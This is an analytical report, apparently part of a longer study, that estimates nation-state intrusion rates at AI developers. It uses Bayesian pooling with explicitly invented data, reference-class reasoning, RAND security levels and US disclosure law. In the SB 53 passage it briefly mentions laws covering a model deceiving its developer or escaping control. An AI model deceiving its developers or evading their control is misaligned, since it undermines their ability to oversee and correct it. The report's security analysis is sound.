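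Intrusions at AI developers may not be independent of intrusions at the firms they are compared with. Anthropic has secured computing capacity from Amazon, Google and Broadcom and rented a large data center tied to Elon Musk's operations, according to Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*. An intruder in a cloud company's network might be able to reach an AI developer's systems. Contractors and vendors can expose AI developers in a similar way, as the Anthropic episode reported by The Next Web showed.

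### Why growth is a problem for every comparison

None of the three groups matches AI developers well on growth. Particle News reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue was roughly $14 billion in February 2026 and $47 billion a few months later, when it filed confidentially for a share offering. Fast growth usually means many new employees, suppliers and systems, each of which could give an intruder a way in, but it also brings in money for security.

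Growth also makes it doubtful that one company's years are exchangeable with each other. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which lists the company's safety and security goals, shows how quickly its defenses may change. In May 2026 the company was skeptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main work processes under extreme security, though it had put little effort into the prototype's physical security, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. That month it also added goals for the physical security of data centers because it was building its own.

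The company's record from 2023 therefore describes a much smaller organization with different systems. A model could include the calendar year or the number of employees as a covariate, but AI developers have had so few compromises that the estimate of either effect would have to come mainly from other sectors' data.

### RAND's security levels

The best public evidence of weak defenses at AI developers uses a scale from a 2024 RAND study. RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including senior staff at frontier AI companies and national security officials. They identified 38 ways to attack a system that holds model weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. They then listed the protections a company would need against five increasingly capable kinds of attacker.

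| Level | Attacks that a system at this level can probably stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| 2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Individual professionals, and skilled groups making little effort |
| 3 | Attacks by crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
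| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Intelligence agencies, in operations they can run over 100 times a year |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The same states, in the few operations that matter most to them |

Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. Level 3 calls for two independent layers of security, level 4 for four and level 5 for eight. RAND considered level 5 impossible to achieve in 2024 and thought companies would probably need help from the national security community to reach it.

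In December 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that two people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully" at level 3.

Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. An outsider could miss defenses that a company keeps secret, and the rating comes from unnamed people. But Faisal points out that Anthropic's own risk report from August is largely consistent with the assessments. Anthropic wrote that its current safeguards do not cover state attackers who use chains of previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, met the standard needed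 for its most capable models. The conclusion that these companies cannot reliably stop a capable state therefore does not depend on the disputed assessments.

### What the ratings mean for exchangeability

AI developers' low security rating is evidence against exchangeability only if the other groups would be rated differently. If a typical chipmaker and a typical defense contractor are also at level 3, the rating is no reason to expect a higher intrusion rate at AI developers. RAND considered off-the-shelf products and standard methods insufficient to defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It also names Google, Microsoft and several US intelligence agencies as having suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. Many firms in all four groups may therefore be unable to keep out a state's hackers.

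An analyst might be able to rate defense contractors on part of the same scale. Level 3 includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171, a US government standard that the Defense Department requires many contractors to meet. It also includes, as a future requirement, the top level of the department's program for certifying contractors' security. The analyst could score AI developers and contractors on these shared requirements, but would need another source for chipmakers and technology firms.

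The scale is also narrower than the compromise rate, because it rates how well a company protects its weights. A company could isolate its weights completely and still have its email hacked several times a year. Level 3 does include company-wide measures, such as continuous penetration testing, so the rating is also relevant to other compromises, but less directly.

Even accurate ratings would not show how much safer one level is than the next. RAND's experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed deeply about the top two. Some thought the level 3 measures were enough against every attacker. If so, moving from level 3 to level 4 would hardly change the rate. Others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states, in which case the move would do little against those states' most important operations.

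Individual flaws are even weaker evidence. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) describes the entry into OpenAI's systems as the latest in a series of breaches, but researchers found the flaws through a program that rewards people for reporting them. RAND requires such a program for level 2. A company with one will have more flaws in the news than an equally vulnerable company without one. Analysts should therefore compare firms with similar programs before concluding that AI developers have more flaws.

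### Reports of espionage

Unusual interest from foreign states would also break exchangeability, because more attempts should lead to more compromises. There is plenty of evidence that foreign states are interested in AI developers. Constantin relays a November 2026 Financial Times article on how large technology companies are responding to foreign spies. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, has an FBI veteran running its corporate security, and uses turnstiles and tented areas to restrict access to parts of its offices. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for roles that monitor its own staff. It wrote in the filing for its November share listing that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities".

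But the same article is also evidence of interest in the other groups. Its examples include a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room, but also an affair at Nvidia and a Russian charged with stalking employees of Palantir, which sells software to the military. Meta does not let other employees enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab. The head of Strider, a company that tracks state espionage, said that Big Tech faces the same kind of targeting as countries. These reports suggest that AI developers have joined the companies that foreign intelligence services care about most, but they don't show that AI developers attract more attempts than Nvidia or a maker of fighter jets.

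Much of this espionage would not count as a compromise. A listening device, for example, records conversations without giving anyone access to a computer system. Such cases show what a state wants, but a state that can get secrets through an employee may have less need to hack the company.

Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reports that the NSA, CISA and the FBI have warned that Chinese AI companies are distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. Defense contractors, chipmakers and large technology firms face no exact equivalent, so this is evidence of interest specific to AI developers. But the Chinese companies can collect outputs through ordinary accounts. Distillation could therefore be an easier substitute for stealing weights, and strong interest would then lead to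 fewer intrusions than expected. Rivals might also still want the secrets that outputs don't reveal.

### When a covariate restores exchangeability

The compromise rate is the number of attempts per year multiplied by the share that succeed. Foreign interest affects the number of attempts, and weak security affects the share that succeed. If AI developers attracted 40% more attempts than the other groups, and each attempt were 40% more likely to succeed, their compromise rate would be about twice that of the other groups.

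An analyst who knew those two figures could include them in the model. The prior for AI developers would then have twice the usual mean, and exchangeability would apply to the remaining differences. The next table shows the effect on the estimate for the invented AI developers. The adjustment changes the prior's mean, which is otherwise 0.11, but not its relative spread.

| Expected rate relative to the other groups (invented data) | Annual probability if τ = 0.64 | Annual probability if τ = 0.31 |
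|---|---|---|
| Half | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| Same | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Double | 9.6% | 15.4% |

The adjustment has a larger effect when sectors are similar, because the estimate then depends more on the prior mean and less on the AI developers' own record. With τ at 0.31, doubling the expected rate raises the estimate from 9.4% to 15.4%. Choosing between plausible values of τ changed the estimate by less, so accounting for a known difference in security may matter more than carefully estimating the spread.

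A covariate can restore exchangeability only if the analyst can measure it the same way in all four groups. The analyst must also be able to estimate its effect from firms other than AI developers, or know it from other research. Firm size comes fairly close to meeting both conditions, because revenue and staff numbers are often public, and several sectors include both large and small firms. Whether a firm runs factories is also easy to find out.

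Security level can't yet be used as a covariate because the published ratings cover only AI developers. If an analyst adds a covariate for "rated too weak to stop a state" that applies only to AI developers, the model can't separate the effect of the rating from anything else that is special about them. If the analyst also has no prior opinion about the size of the effect, the other groups' data no longer influence the estimate, which returns to the AI developers' own rate of one compromise in 20 firm-years. The same happens with any covariate that only one sector has.

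Analysts could instead put an informative prior on the effect, for example by asking security experts how much more often a state would succeed against AI developers than against defense contractors. The experts' answers would be guesses, but other people could see them and disagree. Leaving out the covariate is also a guess, because it assumes the difference is zero.

A state's interest in hacking a firm is harder to measure than the firm's size. Firms could report how many attacks they detect, but the definition of an attack can be broad, as the incidents that contractors reported to the Defense Cyber Crime Center show. A firm with better monitoring also detects more attempts, so a high count might reflect good security as well as strong state interest.

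### Can the data settle the question?

A few years of data cannot show whether AI developers are hacked at the same rate as other firms. Suppose their rate is 0.11 intrusions per firm-year, which is the average in the invented data and roughly the rate from the FBI's list of contractors. The probability of no intrusions in 20 firm-years is then exp(−2.2), or about 11%, so a clean record would not be surprising even if AI developers were no safer than other firms.

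If their rate were 0.22, the probability of a clean record would be only 1.2%, about one-ninth of what it would be at 0.11. The invented AI developers' single compromise is 4.5 times as probable at 0.11 as at 0.22. This is some evidence against a doubled rate, but not enough to outweigh strong reasons for expecting one.

In a standard power calculation, an analyst needs about 83 firm-years of data to distinguish a rate of 0.11 compromises per firm-year from a rate of 0.22. The analyst concludes that the rate is 0.22 if there are at least 15 compromises in that data. This gives about a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the rate is 0.22 when it is 0.11, and about an 80% chance of correctly concluding that it is 0.22. The expected count is 9 at the lower rate and 18 at the higher one.

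With 12 companies to observe, collecting 83 firm-years of data would take about seven years. Reducing both kinds of error to 5% would require about 143 firm-years, or 12 years. At the original error rates, showing that AI developers are safer would also take longer, because safer firms produce fewer events. Distinguishing 0.055 from 0.11 would require about 177 firm-years, or almost 15 years.

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the comparison rate of 0.11 is known exactly, that firms are compromised independently of one another, and that every compromise is detected. They also assume a constant rate, which is implausible for companies that change as fast as AI developers.

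The 11 AI developers other than Microsoft are assumed to have had no state compromises in 33 firm-years. At a rate of 0.11 per firm-year, the probability of that record is only 2.7%. This could be because AI developers are safer than the FBI's contractors, or because their record contains only compromises that became public, whereas the FBI found intrusions that the contractors may not have known about. Including Microsoft raises the probability of so few compromises to 9% if it had one and 24% if it had two.

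Exchangeability is a judgment an analyst makes before seeing the counts, so even a precise estimate of the AI developers' rate would not settle whether they were exchangeable with the other groups. If τ is 0.64, about 14% of sectors have at least twice the typical rate, and a rate of 0.22 would not be surprising. If τ is 0.31, only about 1% do, and the same result would be a reason to doubt a model based on that judgment. Even then, the AI developers may still have been exchangeable with the others before the counts were known.

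### The reference class problem

Any estimate of this kind depends on which group an analyst assigns a company to. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The same person might be a 50-year-old, a smoker and a marathon runner, and the death rates for these groups differ. Anthropic is an AI developer, a software company, a young company and a company with valuable secrets. Each description suggests a different set of comparable firms and a different intrusion rate.

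The estimated intrusion rate can depend heavily on which group a company is placed in. For example, an airline on the FBI's list of 79 contractors also belongs to the defense industry as a whole, and the rates for those two groups differ about a hundredfold, though partly because they count different events.

Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that most other useful theories of probability face a version of the reference class problem, as well as those that define probability as a frequency. He thought that part of the problem disappears if every probability is conditional on a description. On this view, the compromise of Anthropic by a state next year has one probability given that Anthropic is an AI developer and another given that it is a large American software company, but no single probability independent of such descriptions. Hájek conceded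 that a person who has to act still needs to decide which conditional probability to use.

Bayesian statisticians usually reply that a hierarchical model lets analysts use several reference classes instead of choosing one. The model can treat each company as part of its sector and each sector as one of several, with covariates for size or age. The data then help determine how much weight each comparison should get.

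This reply is correct but incomplete, because the analyst still has to choose the sectors and covariates, for example by including chipmakers and excluding restaurants. Adding restaurants would probably lower the average rate and increase the spread between sectors, which would change the estimate for AI developers even though nothing about them had changed. The advantage of the model is that the analyst writes these choices down, so a critic can add restaurants or remove defense contractors and recalculate the estimate.

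## What if some sectors detect and disclose more of their intrusions than others?

A sector that detects or discloses few of its compromises looks safer than it is. Pooled counts therefore reflect differences in detection and disclosure as well as in intrusion rates. In the invented data, the AI developers' recorded rate is less than half the average for the other groups, but a moderate difference in disclosure could explain almost all of that gap. Such a difference is plausible because the laws written for AI developers don't cover ordinary intrusions by states.

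### Why the counts reveal only a product

The disclosure probability π is the share of compromises that somebody detects and that reach the record being counted. Suppose a group has a compromise rate of λ over E firm-years, so its true number of compromises, y, follows a Poisson distribution with mean Eλ. If each compromise independently has a probability π of reaching the record, the chance of z recorded compromises is a sum over every possible true number:

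P(z) = Σ [exp(−Eλ) × (Eλ)^y / y!] × [y! / (z! (y − z)!)] × π^z × (1 − π)^(y − z), for y = z, z + 1, and so on

The two y! terms cancel. The terms that still contain y add up to exp(Eλ(1 − π)) once the powers of z are taken outside the sum, which leaves:

P(z) = exp(−Eλπ) × (Eλπ)^z / z!

The recorded count is therefore also Poisson, with mean Eλπ. Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2018), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, use this model for tuberculosis cases in Brazil. They add that the number of unrecorded cases also has a Poisson distribution, here with mean Eλ(1 − π).

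Since the intrusion rate λ and the disclosure probability π appear only as a product, a rate of 0.05 with full disclosure produces the same distribution of counts as a rate of 0.50 with 10% disclosure. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) points out that full reporting is always a valid solution. An analyst who leaves out π therefore can't detect the mistake from the model's fit.

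Differences in disclosure can also distort the estimate of the between-sector spread τ. The invented data give recorded rates of 0.12 for defense contractors, 0.06 for chipmakers and 0.15 for technology firms. If chipmakers disclose a quarter of their compromises and the other two groups disclose half, the true rates are 0.24, 0.24 and 0.30, and the sectors hardly differ. If chipmakers disclose half and the others a quarter, the true rates are 0.48, 0.12 and 0.60, and the highest is five times the lowest.

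### A worked case

Suppose half of the compromises in the three reference groups are recorded, but only a quarter of those at AI developers are. Dividing each group's recorded rate by π, the share of its compromises that are recorded, gives its true rate.

| Group (invented data) | Recorded rate | π | True rate | Annual probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other three groups, on average | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 19.7% |
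| AI developers | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 18.1% |

The recorded rates differ by a factor of 2.2, but the true rates differ by only 10%. Comparing the groups requires only the ratio of their disclosure probabilities. An insurer setting a premium also needs the probabilities themselves. If every group disclosed half of its compromises, the comparison would be correct, but every recorded rate would be half the true rate.

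An analyst should make this correction inside the model rather than afterwards. Partial pooling with b = 18 gave the AI developers a rate of 0.078. Dividing that by 0.25 gives 0.31, which is too high, because part of the 0.078 came from groups that disclose half of their compromises.

The better method puts the prior on the true rates and replaces E with Eπ. The prior mean becomes 0.22 and, if the relative spread stays the same, the prior counts as 9 firm-years. The AI developers' 20 firm-years at 25% disclosure count as 5 firm-years at full disclosure. Their estimated true rate is (1.98 + 1)/(9 + 5), or 0.213, and their annual probability of compromise rises from 7.4% before the correction to 18.6%. The weight on their own record falls from 53% to 36%, because a record with many gaps gives less information than a complete one of the same length.

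### What each sector has to report

The disclosure probability, π, is the chance of detecting a compromise multiplied by the chance that a detected compromise reaches the record. Reporting laws mainly affect the second factor. If a sector detects half of its compromises and discloses half of those, π is 25%. A law that made every detected compromise public would raise π only to 50%.

The following table compares the main US rules.

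| Rule | Incidents that count | Deadline | Are reports public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense contract clause | Incidents affecting protected defense information, systems that hold it, or critical support | 72 hours from discovery | No |
| Securities rule for listed companies | Incidents material to investors | Four business days after the company finds the incident material | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Access to or theft of model weights only if it causes death or injury, and some other AI harms | 15 days from discovery | No, only anonymized yearly totals |
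| New York's RAISE Act | The same as in California | 72 hours from establishing or reasonably believing that an incident occurred | No, only anonymized yearly totals |

**Defense contractors** have the broadest duty to report. Their contract clause, *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), covers even "potentially adverse" effects on a system, a lower bar than confirmed access. But it applies only to some systems. DC3's *Report a Cyber Incident*, the Pentagon's page for these reports, lists reporting as voluntary when a network compromise doesn't affect Defense Department information. A foreign intelligence service could therefore read a contractor's ordinary business email without triggering the duty.

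The clause also requires the government to protect information that identifies the contractor, although agencies can share it for purposes such as law enforcement and national security. Redspin's *How Many DIB Cyber Incidents Go Unreported* (2026) says that the Pentagon does not publish the reports or a running count. Redspin sells security services to contractors, so it has an interest in making the problem look large, but this claim is nearly right. The public total of over 1,500 reports comes from a GAO audit of the system and stops in 2021. As an example of a case that became public, Redspin cites IEH Corporation, a defense contractor where an intruder allegedly got into a mailbox through a phishing email. The public learned of it from IEH's securities filing, not from a report to the Pentagon.

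**Listed companies** include many of the large technology firms and chipmakers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires them to disclose an incident if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Foreign companies listed in the United States have a similar duty under a different form, according to SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), written by a group of financial trade associations.

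A design theft that would be material to a small chipmaker may not be material to a giant one, so π under this rule is probably lower for the largest firms. The US Attorney General can also delay a disclosure to protect national security or public safety, which is most likely to happen when the intruder is a foreign state. The Justice Department approved such a delay for the 2025 intrusion at F5.

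The SEC's *Joint Petition for Rulemaking* page records a request to rescind the rule and the matching requirement for foreign companies. If the SEC agreed, recorded compromises at listed firms would probably fall even if hackers succeeded as often as before.

**AI developers** have two laws of their own, but neither would reveal much espionage. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's database of AI laws, gives the text of SB 53, which requires developers to report unauthorized access to model weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A state group that quietly copied a model's weights, or read a developer's email for a year, would not trigger a report under that heading. The law also covers harm from catastrophic risks, injuries caused by loss of control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but few state intrusions would qualify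 under any of these.

New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary, emphasizes that the reporting deadline is shorter than California's, but a shorter deadline does not add incidents to the count. The first yearly summaries are due from January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. Both states exempt individual reports from public records requests, and their summaries must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

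This gap follows from the purpose of the two laws, which is to reveal dangerous AI incidents. But an empty summary is not evidence that nobody has hacked an AI developer.

### When an AI developer becomes a listed company

Anthropic planned to raise around $61 billion in a Nasdaq share offering, according to Law360's *AI Giant Anthropic Launches Plans For Estimated $61B IPO*. As a listed company, it would have to disclose material incidents, while private developers can often choose whether to disclose theirs.

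Listing would therefore raise π without necessarily changing λ. If a developer's true rate is 0.20 per year and listing raises its π from 25% to 50%, its expected recorded rate doubles from 0.05 to 0.10. An analyst who fits one constant π to the whole period would conclude that hackers had become twice as successful.

The solution is to divide the record at the listing date. Three years at 25% disclosure and two at 50% count as 1.75 years of full disclosure, not five. The true intrusion rate might also change at that point, since the money from the offering could pay for better security and the publicity could attract more intruders. With the counts alone, it would be impossible to tell how much of any increase in recorded intrusions came from hacking and how much from disclosure.

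Even if every AI developer were publicly listed, their disclosures would not be fully comparable. Google DeepMind already belongs to a listed company, Alphabet, but Alphabet judges whether an intrusion is material to its whole business, so a theft that would be material to Anthropic could be immaterial to Alphabet.

### Why more of the same data does not help

More firm-years make the estimate of λπ more precise, but they can't separate λ from π. With 100 recorded compromises in 2,000 firm-years, the 95% interval for the recorded rate would be 0.041 to 0.061 per firm-year. The true rate, λ, could still be 0.05 if π is 100%, 0.20 if π is 25%, or 0.50 if π is 10%.

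Suppose the AI developers' true rate has the same prior as before (a mean of 0.22 and a weight of 9 firm-years) and every π between 0 and 1 is equally likely. With one recorded compromise in 20 firm-years, the 95% Bayesian interval for their annual probability of compromise is about 3% to 39%. An unlimited number of firm-years at the same recorded rate would narrow this interval only to about 5% to 37%.

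Even that interval depends on what the other sectors contribute. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (2024) warns that a uniform prior on the reporting probability π, combined with either of two standard vague priors on the rate, gives the rate an infinite posterior mean. This happens because the data cannot rule out a very small π, which would imply a very large number of unreported events.

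Monthly counts of hacks would separate λ from π only if the analyst already knew how one intrusion affects the chance of later ones. Some disease models estimate the reporting probability from the link between case counts in successive periods, which weakens when cases are missed. But *Comment on "Under-reported data analysis with INAR-hidden Markov chains"* (2018) shows that in a common model of this type, constant under-reporting cannot be distinguished from complete reporting of a disease whose cases influence several later periods.

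### Remedies inside a pooled model

**A separate π for each sector.** The most direct remedy adds π to the model and gives it an informative prior:

recorded compromises ~ Poisson(E × λ × π)

As before, the sectors' true rates share a common distribution, but each sector has its own prior for π. The next table shows how this affects the results for the invented AI developers. Here π is fixed at 50% for the other groups, while the prior for AI developers gives equal probability to four values.

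| π for AI developers (invented data) | Equivalent firm-years of full disclosure | Annual probability | Probability of this π before the data | After the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 22.8% | 25% | 27% |
| 25% | 5 | 18.6% | 25% | 32% |
| 50% | 10 | 14.2% | 25% | 26% |
| 100% | 20 | 9.6% | 25% | 15% |

Averaged over the four values, the annual probability is 17.2%. The data make full disclosure somewhat less likely, but only because, under the prior, AI developers' true rate is probably similar to the other groups' rates. Someone who thinks AI developers are hacked less often has no reason to accept this as evidence of poor disclosure.

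The prior for π needs a source, and Stoner and colleagues had a good one in the World Health Organization's estimates, based on special studies, that Brazil detected 91%, 84% and 87% of its tuberculosis cases in three successive years. Their prior put π for a typical region between roughly 70% and 96%, a range they deliberately made wider than the estimates implied. In their simulations, the model's intervals were reliable unless the prior was both narrow and far from the truth.

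Nobody has published comparable detection studies for state hacking, so a prior for π here should be much wider. It should also be specific to one record, because a sector's π can differ widely between records. For example, US Transportation Command knew of only two of the 20 state-linked intrusions that the Senate committee found at its contractors.

Covariates can help predict π, and one obvious candidate is whether a company is publicly listed. But Stoner and colleagues found that they could not tell from their model alone whether a covariate affects the true rate or the reporting. Security spending could affect both, so a firm that doubles its spending might record more compromises even though it suffers fewer.

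An analyst can instead count only incidents that every sector has to report under the same rule. Avanzi, Tan and colleagues (2023) do this for breaches of personal information in *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency*, using only the notices that companies file with the attorneys general of eight US states. They argue that studies disagree about whether breaches are becoming more common partly because the usual databases mix news reports, company websites and government notices, and add new sources over time. They think it is safer to assume that the ratio of reported to actual breaches, which they call "reporting propensity", is constant within each state.

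The notices also give the dates of the breach and the report, so Avanzi and colleagues can estimate how many recent breaches have yet to appear. They found reporting delays were growing. Delays are a particular problem when estimating how often AI developers are hacked, because most of their record is recent. An AI developer's compromise in 2025 may not come to light until 2028, while a defense contractor's compromise in 2013 has had more than a decade to do so.

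A common disclosure rule makes sectors' reporting more alike, but π can still differ between them because some may detect intruders better than others. State notification laws cover residents' personal information, so a theft of source code or model weights would usually not count. Securities filings are better suited to modeling compromises by nation-states, but using only those would exclude private AI developers, for which data is already scarcest. With either source, the firm-years must include companies that reported nothing, which Cyentia's denominator leaves out.

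A researcher could run a confidential survey that asks firms in all four groups the same question, such as how many confirmed state intrusions they had in the past two years. This would avoid most of the differences in disclosure law, and it would count incidents too small to matter to investors. Firms with embarrassing records might refuse to answer, so the researcher would need to report how many refused in each group.

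A survey still misses compromises that the firms never noticed. To reduce that problem, the analyst could have independent investigators search the networks of a random sample of firms in each group. In the tuberculosis simulations, adding some fully reported counts reduced uncertainty more than tightening the prior on π did. The investigators won't find every state intruder, but comparing their findings with the firms' own lists would give the analyst some direct evidence of how much each sector misses.

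## How does the choice of grouping change the estimated annual probability?

In the invented data, the AI developers' estimated annual probability of compromise is 5.3% if an analyst compares them only with chipmakers and 9.2% if only with large technology firms. With a stronger prior, the figures are 5.6% and 12.3%. All four estimates use the recorded counts, without correcting for undisclosed compromises, so that only the grouping changes within each pair.

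### The same record under seven groupings

The grouping changes only the prior mean, which is the average rate of the sectors the analyst chooses for comparison. The AI developers have one compromise in 20 firm-years under every grouping. The table covers every combination of the three sectors, using a prior worth 18 firm-years, as in the first partial pooling calculation, and one worth 92, from the method of moments.

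| Sectors compared with AI developers (invented data) | Average rate | Annual probability, prior worth 18 firm-years | Annual probability, prior worth 92 firm-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | 0.060 | 5.3% | 5.6% |
| Chipmakers and defense contractors | 0.090 | 6.6% | 7.9% |
| Chipmakers and technology firms | 0.105 | 7.2% | 9.0% |
| All three | 0.110 | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Defense contractors | 0.120 | 7.9% | 10.1% |
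| Defense contractors and technology firms | 0.135 | 8.5% | 11.2% |
| Technology firms | 0.150 | 9.2% | 12.3% |

With the weaker prior, the comparison sectors' average gets 47% of the weight, so raising that average by 0.01 raises the AI developers' estimated rate by 0.0047. With the stronger prior, the average gets 82% of the weight, and the same change raises the estimate by 0.0082.

When AI developers are grouped with chipmakers, the strength of the prior hardly matters, because the chipmakers' rate of 0.06 is close to the AI developers' own 0.05. It matters a lot when they are grouped with technology firms, whose rate is three times their own. Grouping them with defense contractors gives nearly the same estimate as grouping them with all three sectors, because the defense contractors' rate is close to the three-sector average.

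Some of the difference between groupings may be due to chance. Even if chipmakers and technology firms had the same true rate, their counts would be at least as far apart as 6 and 15 about 8% of the time.

A single comparison sector also provides almost no information about how much sectors differ, so the analyst must get the prior's weight from another source. The table holds that weight fixed. For the weaker prior, holding the relative spread fixed instead would give a slightly narrower range, from 5.4% when AI developers are grouped with chipmakers to 8.5% when they are grouped with technology firms.

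### Five developers with the same unknown rate

An insurer that covers several AI developers needs to know the chance that a state will compromise at least one of them. Suppose five developers share one rate, λ, which nobody knows exactly. At any given λ, the chance that all five have a clean year is exp(−5λ). Averaging this over the posterior gives the chance of at least one compromise among them:

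1 − [(b + E)/(b + E + 5)]^(a + y)

Beside chipmakers, a is 18 × 0.06, or 1.08, and the result is 1 − (38/43)^2.08, or 23%.

| Sectors compared with AI developers (invented data) | At least one of five, prior worth 18 firm-years | At least one of five, prior worth 92 firm-years |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | 23% | 25% |
| All three | 31% | 38% |
| Defense contractors | 32% | 41% |
| Technology firms | 37% | 48% |

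The outcomes for the five developers are not independent, because the rate is unknown, and if it turns out to be high, it is high for all five. If a state compromises one of them, the estimated chance for each of the others in the same year rises from 7.4% to 9.7%. It would therefore be wrong to calculate the chance of at least one compromise by multiplying the five chances of a clean year, which gives 1 − 0.926^5, or 32%.

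The error is small here, since the correct figure is 31%. It is larger for the chance that a state compromises three or more of the five, where multiplication gives 0.4% and the correct figure is 0.7%. An insurer that used the lower figure could set aside too little money for a year with several claims.

Compromises can occur together for reasons besides the shared rate. An intruder who breached a cloud company used by several developers might reach all of them, and the formula leaves this out. But if the developers' rates differ, a compromise at one is weaker evidence about the rest.

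### When is it better to combine groups?

In *Combining Possibly Related Estimation Problems* (1973), Bradley Efron and Carl Morris compared applying Stein's shrinkage method to two groups of quantities separately with applying it to both groups at once. *Simultaneous Estimation of Means of Classified Normal Observations* (Akai, 1989) summarizes their result as showing that separate estimation is better if the true values vary much more in one group than in the other, and combined estimation is better if they vary about equally.

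The 1975 paper by Efron and Morris contains a formula that helps explain this. Suppose an analyst measures k quantities, each with an error variance of 1, and their true values have a variance of A around some initial guess. Shrinking the measurements toward that guess by Stein's method lowers the total expected squared error from k to

k − (k − 2)/(1 + A)

The 2 in this formula is the cost of having to estimate how much to shrink. Two separate analyses pay that cost twice.

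With two groups of ten quantities, if every true value equals the guess, a combined analysis lowers the total error from 20 to 2, while separate analyses lower it to 4. If the second group's true values instead have a variance of 9, and the first group's still equal the guess, separate analyses lower the error to 11.2, because they move the first group's estimates a lot toward the guess and the second group's very little. A combined analysis has to move both groups' estimates by the same fraction, so it lowers the error only to about 16.5. The two methods do equally well when the second group's variance is about 1.

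These results assume normally distributed measurements with equal and known error variances, and at least three quantities in each group. They also assume that the analyst wants the lowest total error across both groups. Hacking counts are not normally distributed, the records differ in length, and only the error in the AI developers' estimate matters here. The 1973 analysis can therefore help identify what to consider when choosing a grouping, but it can't determine which sectors to include.

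Efron and Morris also proposed a compromise between the two methods that improved on both over a wide range of variance ratios. Dey's later *On the Choice of Coordinates in Simultaneous Estimation of Normal Means* found that combined estimation is better than separate estimation for normal priors and various longer-tailed priors, as long as the analyst specifies the prior accurately. Separate estimation can be better when the analyst knows much less about some quantities than the prior implies. AI developers may be such a case, since analysts know much less about them than about defense contractors.

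The 1973 paper is about groups whose true values have different spreads, but the main worry about AI developers is that their average rate may be different. Akai's simulation is closer to that problem. It has four groups of three quantities, so the raw measurements have a total expected error of 12. When all the true values were equal, shrinking toward the overall average gave an error of 2.3, compared with 5.3 for shrinking toward each group's average. When the group averages were far apart, the errors were 7.3 and 5.3. Akai also tested an estimator that used the data to choose between these methods or to mix them. Its error was 3.9 when the true values were equal, which is clearly worse than shrinking toward the overall average but better than shrinking toward each group's average. When the group averages were far apart, its error was 5.2, slightly better than either method.

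Akai derived that estimator from a model with an overall average, a group effect and an individual effect, the same structure as the model of firms within sectors. An analyst who uses such a model doesn't have to either combine all the data or separate it completely, but still has to define the groups.

### The cost of choosing the wrong sector

*Simultaneous Inference* (Efron, 2008) describes the choice of grouping as a tradeoff between variance and bias. Combining more data reduces the variance, but the result may be "a good estimate of the wrong quantity". Efron's main example compares brain scans of six dyslexic children with those of six others at 15,443 locations. An analysis of all the locations together found 198 significant differences, nine of them in the back half of the brain. Separate analyses of the two halves found 281 in the front and none in the back, so the combined analysis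 had missed differences in the front and reported doubtful ones in the back.

The same tradeoff appears in the invented data. Suppose the AI developers' true rate is 0.06, the same as the chipmakers' recorded rate, but the analyst compares them with technology firms. If the prior is worth 18 firm-years, the expected squared error is 0.0026, slightly less than the 0.0030 from using the AI developers' own record alone. If the prior is worth 92 firm-years, the error is 0.0056, almost twice what it would be without pooling. A poor choice of sector does little harm unless the prior is strong.

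An analyst can avoid a strict choice of sectors by using Efron's relevance function, which gives each case a weight between 0 and 1 based on how similar it is to the case of interest. If technology firms get a weight of 1 and the other two sectors get 0.5 each, the weighted average rate is 0.12, and the AI developers' estimated annual probability is 7.9% with the weaker prior. The analyst still has to judge the weights, but can treat technology firms as the best comparison without discarding the other sectors.

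With more groups, an analyst could use the data to decide which ones belong together. *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation* cites 2023 research on business decisions that takes a similar approach.

That 2026 paper reports that pooling within clusters of similar problems can give better results than pooling all the problems together, particularly when they differ a lot. Three sectors are too few to cluster this way.

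### Grouping by size instead of sector

An analyst could also ignore sectors and compare AI developers with firms of similar size. There is some support for this, because size made a bigger difference than sector in the Cyentia Institute's study.

The gap between large and small firms may be shrinking. Cyentia found that over about 15 years, the probability more than doubled for smaller firms and fell for those with over $100 billion in revenue, by between a third and a half (the figure varies within the study). Cyentia also suspects that some records attribute subsidiaries' incidents to their parent companies, which would make large groups of companies look less secure than their individual businesses are.

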